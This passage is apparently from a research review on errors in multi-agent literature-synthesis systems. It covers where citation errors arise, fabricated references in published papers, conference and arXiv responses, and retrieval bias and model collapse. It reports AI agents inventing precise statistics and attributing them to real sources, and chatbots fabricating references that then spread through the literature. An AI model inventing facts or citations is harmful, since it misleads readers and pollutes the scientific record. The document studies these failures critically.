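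MS-Agent's citation recall is low partly because its agents cite each other's notes by internal codes, and some of these codes remain in the final report. The codes mean nothing to a reader, so Hirsch and colleagues don't count them as citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations, often precise statistics that the orchestrator had invented and attributed to real sources.

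### How the orchestrator can be fairly accurate and still cause most errors

AI-Q's orchestrator made errors in 30.9% of its sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researchers, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. Both orchestrator figures can be high or low independently because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of errors. AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7%, so about 413 of every 1,000 sentences that need a citation lack full support. If the orchestrator introduced an error in 309 of those 1,000 sentences, it could account for about 75% of the 413. The traced share of 84.7% (200 of about 236 errors) is somewhat higher, but it comes from a different set of sentences.

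The researchers' errors matter less because many never reach the report. The orchestrator leaves out much of their notes, and it may use only the correct part of a sentence that contains an error.

The method also tends to assign errors to the orchestrator, because it tests the orchestrator first and stops at the first error. In the drug X example, it would stop at the missing citation and miss that the searcher had dropped the dose. If a researcher writes a true statement without a source and the orchestrator repeats it, the method counts the error as the orchestrator's, although the researcher lost the source. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a similar weakness in earlier methods, which look for one decisive error although small ones can accumulate. The 84.7% is therefore better read as the share of errors that the orchestrator introduced or could have prevented.

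The judge model's mistakes also add uncertainty. Its label matched the final human label for 76% of 50 sentences, and with so few sentences the true rate could be from about 63% to 86%. The two people who first labelled each sentence agreed well but not perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). All 50 sentences came from AI-Q, so the check provides little evidence about the judge's accuracy on the other two systems. When the judge wrongly blames the orchestrator, the search also ends there, which would inflate the orchestrator's share of errors. The large differences between steps are probably real despite these problems, but a difference of a few points may not be.

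### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with the raw snippets from the pages they cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information. The table gives each score with its standard error.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
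| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Raw snippets | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| New instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Hirsch and colleagues call the gain in recall substantial, but it could easily be due to chance. If the original and the snippet version were independent samples, the difference of 5.2 points would have a standard error of √(3.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.7, and a 95% interval from −6 to 16. The interval for the gain from the instruction is almost as wide. Because every version answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would be more precise. But either gain would be statistically significant only if the two versions' scores were strongly correlated across questions, at roughly 0.75 or more.

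Both repairs gained about 5 points, but this is also weak confirmation because both were compared with the same original run. If that run happened to go badly, both gains would be inflated.

There is better evidence that the instruction changed the orchestrator's behavior. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but other citation errors rose from about 22% to 47%, so the model may often have added a citation that supported only part of the sentence. Both repairs take little effort and neither visibly harmed the reports, so they are worth trying even though the size of the benefit is unknown.

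### Architecture or model strength?

Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher agents but only about 30% of those by its orchestrator, and MS-Agent had a similar pattern. Hallucinations may make up a smaller share of the orchestrator's errors because its task is easier, since other agents have already condensed the material, or because it runs on a stronger model. AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2 and its researchers on a small open-weight model, while MS-Agent used GPT-5 for the orchestrator and smaller versions of GPT-5 elsewhere. Since the role and the model changed together, the study can't separate their effects.

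Hirsch and colleagues lean towards model strength as the explanation, because TrajectoryKit used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role and hallucinated at every stage. Error rates in page summaries also support this view. GPT-5 nano made errors in 0.9% of its summaries and gpt-oss-20b in 14.9%, although gpt-oss-20b sometimes had to summarise much longer pages.

But the task seems to matter too, judging by other results from the same study. TrajectoryKit used the same model in every role, yet its error rate rose from 14.9% for page summaries to 50.0% for notes and 92.5% for the report. In MS-Agent, the weakest model had the lowest error rate because it had the simplest job. These comparisons are rough because the scoring rules differ between roles. To settle the question, researchers would have to run one system several times, with the same model in every role each time.

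In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) blame the workflow for agents' errors. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in an otherwise unchanged system from Salesforce and ran it on 20 questions. Their measure of late-stage error propagation fell only from 43.4% to 42.7%. However, this measure seems to describe when errors occur during a run, not how many there are, so a model that made half as many errors at the same stages would get the same score.

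Results for *AgentDisCo* (2026), a system that pairs a writing agent with a critic, suggest that both explanations are partly right. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system had a citation accuracy of 89.1%, more than 10 points higher than that of Google's deep research agent with the same model. Switching to a stronger model raised the system's accuracy to 93.6%.

Zhan and colleagues studied source errors, meaning errors that led to further errors. In the deep research agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of these occurred in the first third of the run. This measure favors early mistakes, which have many later steps to affect, and leaves out mistakes in the final report, which have none. The result also seems to contradict Hirsch and colleagues about when errors begin, but both can be right, because most errors in a report can begin at the end even if the ones that spread begin early.

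Their study also found that agents neglect relevant material they retrieve. Among the most relevant topics, the agents ignored 84% of those covered by only a few passages and 74% of those covered by many. An agent could easily omit a side effect reported in only one trial of drug X, even if its search had found the trial. The researchers chose their 100 questions because agents often hallucinated on them, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

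### Repeated summaries and repeated edits

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of handing work to a new agent from the effect of summarising it. Models played small, eight-round text games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played all the rounds and remembered everything. In another, a new agent played each round with only a 300-character note from the previous agent. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average score, out of 5, in the last four rounds of the ten games where relying on notes lowered its score the most.

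| What the agent playing the round has | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier rounds | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of earlier rounds | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Condensing the record once lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82. The losses were smaller across all 56 games, where the single agent scored 4.41, notes based on the record scored 4.16, and notes based on other notes scored 3.77. Letting the writer see the full record helped a lot, while asking for more careful notes made little difference.

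This supports the reasoning behind the snippet repair, which gives the orchestrator material closer to the sources. The games differ from literature reviews, though, because the players had to work out rules that no single round revealed. A researcher reading a trial of drug X only has to pass on a result reported in the paper. Liu found that notes preserved this kind of established knowledge fairly well. When GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly in one note, it also did so in the next note in 89% of cases.

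An agent may follow a misleading summary even when it also has the original evidence. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), models had the underlying data and an earlier agent's outdated conclusion, but no newer note to correct it. They followed the outdated conclusion in 69% to 97% of cases.

A system can also damage a report while editing it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit documents from 52 fields and then undo each edit. One task was to split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and merge them again. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is damage. After 20 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all models was 50%.

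About 80% of this damage came from a few large failures, in which a pair of steps lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. Many other edits left the document almost intact, so a few successful edits are poor evidence that the next one will be safe. Longer documents also fared worse. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) but only 60% of those with 10,000.

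The test was deliberately severe, and it didn't measure citations or use separate agents with different roles. The same researchers point out in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026) that commercial systems can reduce such damage by checking their work between steps. The most relevant case for a literature review is an orchestrator that repeatedly revises its own draft. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator replaces the whole draft at every revision, so it can alter sentences that were already correct.

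### Choosing the evidence before writing

Some systems try to prevent these losses by selecting the evidence for each section before writing it. In *VeriTrace* (2026), a planner decides what points a section will make and links each one to exact quotations from the sources. The agent writing the section receives only those quotations from the sources. It can also read the end of the preceding text, but the software removes the citations so that the agent can't reuse them for a different claim.

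*DeepSurvey* (2026) assigns papers to sections rather than quotations to points. The writer works from notes on those papers. After each paragraph, the system checks the citations and has the model rewrite the paragraph if it finds an error. This is more thorough than checking whether links work, but an error in the notes could still reach the report.

According to ArthurChiao's translation of Anthropic's description of its research system, a lead agent gathers findings from its sub-agents and passes them to a separate citation agent when the research is finished. The citation agent can specialise in matching claims to sources, but choosing sources after the claims are made carries the same risk of a poor match as OpenScholar's final step.

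Selecting evidence before writing works only if the system selects the right passages. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) found that models were generally good at identifying the right document but struggled to pick the exact passage that supported a claim. A quotation can also omit a qualification from the sentence before it. If the planner leaves out a trial, the writer can't mention it.

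## False references in published papers

A false reference in an agent's report usually misleads one reader, but many more people may trust it if that reader copies it into a published paper. In May 2026, two research teams released audits of about 2.5 million papers each, counting references to works that don't exist. Both found a steep rise since 2024, but one team's rate for biomedical papers is more than twenty times the other's.

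### Measuring the rise above a baseline

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which holds mainly social science and law) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. They counted any title they still couldn't find as unmatched.

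An unmatched title may belong to a real work, such as a book in Japanese that no database lists, or the software may have misread it. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as fabricated. They treat the unmatched rate from before 2023, when few researchers had access to a chatbot, as the normal error rate of their method and count only the rise above it:

share of fabricated references = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

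Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 references were unmatched in 2021 and 140 in 2025. The estimated rate of fabricated references in 2025 is then 40 per 10,000, or 0.4%, although nobody can say which of the 140 are fabricated. Subtracting the 2021 rate removes any error that stays constant. But if ordinary errors had grown from 100 to 120 per 10,000, only 20 references would be fabricated, and the estimate would be twice the true number.

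Zhao and colleagues apply this logic with a regression. Their estimates for August 2025, the last month in their data, are:

| Collection | Share of references fabricated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for the whole of 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references, which assumes that the trends continued to December. PubMed Central contributes almost two thirds of the August total, and its figure is estimated from a random tenth of its papers.

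The fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers, so a few worthless papers can't explain the increase. The share of arXiv papers in which up to 10% of references are unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half are unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

A correction by another researcher shows why the baseline matters. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, İlter (2026) reported in January that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research led to no identifiable work. He replaced that result in November after reading the reference lists from the authors' source files instead of PDFs, which yielded 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. His first program had misread many identifiers, and none of the 939 citations it had classed as phantoms was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues also had to read some reference lists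 from PDFs, but their method cancels out such mistakes if they are equally common before and after 2023.

### Confirming references one by one

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues identified individual fabricated references in open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026, and reported their audit in a letter in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software looked up the identifier given for each reference, such as a PMID, and compared the record with the details in the paper. If the two didn't match and several filters didn't mark the mismatch as a false alarm, the software searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. References found in none of these counted as fabricated, while references to real papers with a wrong identifier counted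 as ordinary errors.

Topaz and colleagues classified 4,046 of the 97.1 million references they could check as fabricated. These appeared in 2,810 papers. They estimate that 91% of such classifications are correct, so about 360 of the 4,046 probably refer to real works.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

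Most of the affected papers (91%) had one or two fabricated references. In one paper, on a technique for urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fabricated. All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists.

The rate was higher for review articles (16.7 per 10,000 papers) than for other papers (10.6 per 10,000). Reviews usually have longer reference lists, which give them more chances to include a false reference, so the higher rate doesn't mean that a given reference in a review is more likely to be false.

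### Why the two audits differ

Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as Topaz and colleagues confirmed in more than three years. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found at the end of 2025, which was 51 per 10,000 papers.

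Much of the difference may come from references that Topaz and colleagues didn't check. The papers contained about 126 million references, and they left out about 29 million that lacked a usable identifier. (Practical Neurology describes these as references without PubMed identifiers, but Badalova and Mayr write that a DOI was also enough.) If fabricated references were equally common in both groups, checking the rest would have raised the count by only about 30%. But they are probably far more common among references without an identifier, because publishers often add identifiers by searching a database for the cited paper, and a search for an invented paper should find nothing. To explain the whole difference, about 1.2% of the unchecked references would have to be fabricated, compared with about 0.01% of the checked ones in late 2025.

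The audit could also have missed fabricated references among those it checked. Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of the references they flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate may be too high, because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. Before the search in Google Scholar removed more false alarms, 1.54% of all references were unmatched, so a slight increase in ordinary errors would inflate the estimate. Ordinary errors may have increased because databases take time to record new work. They have had years to add the works that papers from 2021 cite, but only months to add the newest works cited in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues report that several alternative analyses gave similar results.

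Their method also misses some false references. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It accepts a title that no database lists if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented paper can pass once enough authors have copied the reference.

The 4,046 confirmed cases are best read as a minimum for biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the total, though it could be far off. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a third estimate, by *Nature*, that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references. That estimate covers more than biomedicine, but it also suggests that the problem is much larger than the confirmed cases.

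### Conference papers

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They found false references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked the flagged references by hand and confirmed a false one in 10% of those papers. They considered only references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the same family, so they probably missed some false references.

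Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a higher rate in *Phantom References*. About one in twenty papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably false, including real works cited with badly wrong author lists. They used RefChecker, which wrongly flagged half of the good references in Badalova and Mayr's test. They did not count small errors such as a wrong year, which should prevent many false alarms, but the rate is less certain than one based on checking every case by hand.

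The numbers are smaller in computing education. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found 30 false references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and early 2026. The field's Technical Symposium had three false references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Seventeen of the 30 references combined a real title with at least some invented authors, so a check of titles alone would have accepted them.

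### What links the rise to AI

None of these studies observed which tool wrote a reference, so the evidence that AI caused most of the rise is circumstantial. The increase followed the spread of chatbots and was larger in computer science and the social sciences, where researchers often use AI to write. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Papers with more signs of AI writing had more fabricated references, and so did subfields with more such papers (a correlation of 0.44).

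A correlation of 0.44 means estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. AI-like wording also can't show where a reference came from, because an author may use a model only to polish the abstract.

Topaz and colleagues name paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible cause. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers from 2025 that contained 15 fabricated references in total. Paper mills may also use AI, so the two explanations overlap. Sakai and colleagues add that authors may copy a false reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager. A model may have created that reference even if the authors who copied it didn't use AI themselves.

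The timing is also hard to explain, because the steepest rise in false references began in mid-2024, although ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. But the rise on arXiv steepened at about the same time, and preprints don't have to wait for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the increase was delayed because AI search tools and research agents, which supply citations automatically, arrived after ChatGPT.

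If they are right, literature synthesis agents may have caused part of the problem. Tay blames almost all of it on ordinary chatbots that cite from memory. He checked 100 references from the academic tools Consensus and Undermind. A verification service flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty details. Finding no fabrications in 100 references is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and his test didn't include general-purpose deep research agents. The result does suggest that dedicated academic tools are unlikely to be the main source. To find that source, researchers would have to ask authors how they obtained each reference in the affected papers, or study logs of the authors' work.

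### Who gets the credit

A reference to an invented paper can still credit a real person. Zhao and colleagues linked the author names in arXiv references to profiles of real researchers. Names in fabricated references were 22% less likely to match anyone, which means many of the authors are invented too. The matched researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those credited in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names.

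The matching method may account for some of this. Zhao and colleagues accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the matched person's work. An invented name is more likely to pass that test by chance if it matches that of someone who has written about many subjects.

The real references in the same papers also favoured productive and highly cited authors, compared with the reference lists of similar papers. This fits the experiments in which models chose more popular papers than human authors had. Any such shift would affect far more credit than the fabricated references do, because real references vastly outnumber them. But people who cite fabricated works tend to be inexperienced, and newcomers may cite famous researchers whether or not they use AI. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those in a comparison group.

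Some false references deny authors credit for their work. One in Denny and colleagues' collection gives the correct title and DOI of a real paper on AI and programming education, but lists as authors three prominent researchers who didn't write it. Readers would credit those three, although a database that counts citations by DOI would still credit the real authors.

### What moderation and peer review catch

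Before a preprint appears on arXiv, moderators screen it with the help of software. Zhao and colleagues had data on 30,981 manuscripts that moderators rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of the papers containing the rest for reasons other than the fabricated references.

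Peer review seems to remove even fewer fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The true share may be lower if the estimate includes some references to real but unlisted works, which authors have no reason to remove. Journal prestige offers limited protection. The top tenth of biomedical journals had clearly lower rates of fabricated references and the bottom tenth clearly higher ones, but rates in between followed no consistent pattern.

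According to a statement by ACL, reviewers found many non-existent references in papers submitted for its 2026 conference, and the organisers rejected those papers. A final check before publication still found such references in more than 100 papers that had passed review.

### Corrections, rejections and bans

At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Many of those papers were recent, and a correction can take months. Retractions happen in extreme cases. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly didn't exist.

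Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers they have already published. The scanning costs little. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents a paper, though most of the work is checking the software's warnings by hand.

Conferences have reacted more strongly than journals, though not uniformly:

- ACL rejected the 100 or more papers from its final check, after human experts had confirmed every flagged reference. It later decided that the authors must go through the normal process to resubmit.
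- ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them without review.
- EMNLP 2026 has software from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, check every reference in every submission. Senior committee members verify the warnings. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar all the authors from EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.
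- NeurIPS had not settled on a policy in January 2026, after an outside analysis found false references in at least 53 accepted papers, as the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) describes.

Sakai and colleagues argue that a false reference alone shouldn't lead to immediate punishment, because the author may have copied it in good faith. They would rather give authors tools to check their papers before submission. ACL disagrees, holding that authors must confirm every source themselves, wherever the reference came from. That seems reasonable, since an author who cites a paper ought to have opened it. The larger danger is punishing authors for references that are real. İlter's first program would have led to false accusations against dozens of authors, so human checks like ACL's are essential.

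In May 2026, arXiv announced that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year suspension. Suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as hallucinated references or a chatbot's comments left in the text. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the policy enforces existing rules and that arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. After the year, some authors must submit papers that have passed peer review elsewhere, typically three, before the restriction ends. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

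The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section had already stopped accepting review articles without proof of peer review because it was receiving so many AI-generated ones. Fabricated references are more common in biomedical reviews, so this rule may keep some out, although peer review misses most of them.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had almost doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. They rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, and submissions might have risen more without it. Even if the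 cap works, it may do little directly about false references, because they are spread across many papers and an author can include one in a single submission. Its main benefit would be giving moderators more time for each paper.

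## How generated reviews can distort later reviews and models

Later authors, agents and models draw on the published literature, so an error in one review can be repeated in many others. Contamination occurs when generated errors, or whole generated reviews, enter this literature. It can do harm in four ways. Authors may copy a false reference so often that search engines list it like a real paper. An agent may retrieve a generated review instead of the studies behind it. Several generated reviews may repeat one study and look like independent support for it. Generated text may also enter the training data of new models. The spread of false references has been documented, but the evidence for the other three comes mostly from simulations and theory.

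### Non-existent papers that collect citations

Authors cited non-existent papers long before chatbots. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes an article, "The art of writing a scientific article", which the publisher Elsevier had made up to show how to format a reference. Neither the article nor its journal exists, but it had almost 400 citations in the Web of Science database. In *The phantom reference strikes again*, Anne-Wil Harzing (2019) attributes these citations to careless writing, weak quality control and possibly a software bug. By Harzing's later count, the article had over 500.

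A newer example is an article attributed to the education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Williamson never wrote it and traced its citations through Google Scholar, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). The article had 43 citations when Tay discussed it in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, but they come from low-quality outlets whose dates may be wrong.

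The 43 citations don't show that authors copied the reference from each other, because a chatbot may have given it to several of them. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* explains that invented references are predictable combinations of real names, journals and keywords. Identical misprints would be better evidence of copying. In 2003, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite. Tay points out that researchers still lack good data on how false references spread from one paper to another.

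Google Scholar can make a false reference look more credible. When it can't match a reference to any document, it may create an entry for the cited work, label it as a citation, and count later citations towards it. This is useful for real works that aren't online, such as old printed books, but a non-existent paper can get the same kind of entry. Zhao and colleagues found that, in the references of all four of their collections, such entries for untraceable works have become much more common since 2024. *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, also describes non-existent papers that can appear in searches because other papers cite them.

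OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which many academic agents search, don't seem to create these entries, according to Tay. But any index can link a false reference to a real paper with a similar title. Naddaf and Quill describe one case in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited one of his publications, but he didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

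An agent that tries to verify a false reference may find only sources that repeat it. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the Williamson article. ChatGPT answered that the article existed and pointed to a journal's web page that cited it. This is false corroboration, in which a repeated error is mistaken for independent evidence. A paid version that reasoned for longer sometimes found a social media post by the supposed authors and identified the article as fake, but its answers varied with the prompt.

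Better models may invent fewer references, but they won't remove those already in print. Topaz told Retraction Watch that this contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

### Generated reviews in search results

An agent looking for trials of drug X may find a generated review that summarises them. If the agent relies on that review, it inherits any errors the review contains. This will happen more often if search tools rank generated text above human-written text.

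In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested neural retrievers, the programs behind semantic search. They used pairs of passages with the same meaning, one written by a person and one rewritten by a language model. When a collection contained both versions, the retrievers tended to rank the rewritten ones higher, which is known as source bias.

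Later tests showed that the preference for LLM-generated text depends on the retriever's training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced it in four retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches with labels for the relevant passages. They then tested one of the four, Contriever, without that training. The table shows how well it ranked relevant human-written and LLM-generated passages in a collection of scientific abstracts; higher scores are better.

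| Contriever | Human, first result | Rewritten, first result | Human, top five | Rewritten, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before MS MARCO | 27.7 | 22.7 | 47.1 | 44.1 |
| After MS MARCO | 24.0 | 31.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 |

The training reversed the preference. The gap is much smaller over the top five results than for the first result alone, so it should matter less to an agent that reads many results.

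*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured generated passages in all 70 comparisons, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight had mixed preferences. In a collection of scientific papers, the five favoured generated text by only 0.04 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 would mean generated text took all of the top five places. One general-purpose retriever favoured human text by 0.52.

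Researchers disagree about why retrievers favor generated text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers overrate predictable text, which language models tend to produce. Xion and Nejdl found little support for this when they measured predictability with the retrievers themselves, and Huang and colleagues found only a tiny correlation between predictability and rank. Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that retrievers learn to treat surface features like fluency as signs of relevance, because passages that people label as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, and that generated text has the same features. Balancing these features in the training data reduced the preference in their tests, which suggests that developers can fix much of it.

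All these tests compare two versions of the same passage, but an agent has to choose between a review and a study. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice. It found that trained retrievers favour comprehensive summaries of mainstream topics over niche or technical text, regardless of relevance. This preference would make human-written reviews rank higher, as much as generated ones, and make the original trials rank lower.

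Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated a web that fills up with generated summaries. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten web pages and gradually added 20 articles that a small model had written by combining those pages. Generated articles ended up making up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results.

Answer accuracy hardly changed, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the shift. The ranking may have been reasonable, because 67% of the generated articles were correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. The model also had instructions to include search keywords, which probably helped its articles more than ordinary reviews. The preference wasn't limited to neural retrievers, since the keyword search and a language model that ranked the pages gave much the same result.

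Chatbots already cite many AI-generated web pages. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, ran the pages that ChatGPT cited through a detector, which classed 38.9% as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of the study's questions compared things such as products or businesses. For more general questions, the June figure was 27.5%. Detectors make mistakes, and the share among scientific papers could be very different.

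Generated review articles are harder to count because many authors use AI only to polish their own text. arXiv's decision to require proof of peer review for computer-science reviews suggests that there are many generated ones. The ranking experiments used web pages and rewritten passages, so they don't show how often an agent relies on a generated review instead of the studies it summarizes.

### Several reviews that repeat one study

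Suppose that a generated review misreports trial A of drug X, and four later reviews copy the mistake. Suppose also that the claim starts with even odds of being true, and that each independent review reporting it doubles those odds. The five reviews contain only one review's worth of evidence, so an agent that finds them should put the odds at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If it treats them as independent, it will put the odds at 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or 97%, and be much too confident even if it describes every review faithfully.

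Yu, Kim and Kim's simulation has the same structure, because all 20 generated articles drew on the same ten pages. They didn't test whether the repetition made the answers more confident.

Druck and Smith studied what happens when a model retrieves articles that were based on its own answers. In each round, the model answered a question ten times using web pages, then expanded one answer into an article, which the researchers added to the collection. In the most realistic version, a search program chose which passages the model saw in the next round, so the new articles competed with the original pages.

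The researchers classed the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same items, such as the same video games. For questions without such items, the answers had to be paraphrases of each other. In the largest test, with 742 questions and GPT-5.2, the share of questions with collapsed answers rose from 7% to 74%. Across all 1,528 simulations, which also used Gemini and Claude models, 79.6% ended in collapse. No collapse occurred without the added articles.

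Models relied heavily on their own articles. In one test, the citation rate was 38.9% for these articles, 9.4% for other AI-generated pages and 7.4% for human-written pages. Quality explains only part of the gap, because among texts with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the rates were still 38.2% for the model's own articles and 13.3% for the original pages. The model may favour its own style or content that matches the answer it would give anyway, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

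Worryingly, chance partly decided which answer survived. Identical answers are not a problem in themselves, because they can all be correct, and a question with a settled answer should produce them. But when Druck and Smith ran one question nine times, different items survived each time. Between 7% and 10% of the items that every first-round answer had named were missing by the end. In the same way, a side effect of drug X could disappear from later reviews without any new evidence against it. The simulations left out new human-written pages, though, which would probably slow the process.

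### Generated text in training data

A model trained on the output of another model can lose what was rare in the original data. Druck and Smith illustrate this with someone who rolls a die ten times, never gets a 2, and makes a new die whose odds match those rolls. The new die can never show a 2, and neither can any die based on it. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one of the six numbers about 73% of the time.

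Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in the *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. The models' text became less varied and eventually made little sense. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

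Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that real text remains available when new text appears. They argued that the damage has a limit if generated data is added to the real data instead of replacing it.

A simple case shows why. A first model estimates an average from T real measurements, each with variance σ². It then generates T artificial measurements around its estimate, and the next model learns from those. If every model uses only the newest batch, each adds a fresh error to the old ones:

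variance after n models = n × σ² / T

If the batches accumulate, the nth model averages all n of them. The newest batch has a weight of only 1/n, so its random error adds only 1/n² as much variance:

variance after n models = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ² / T

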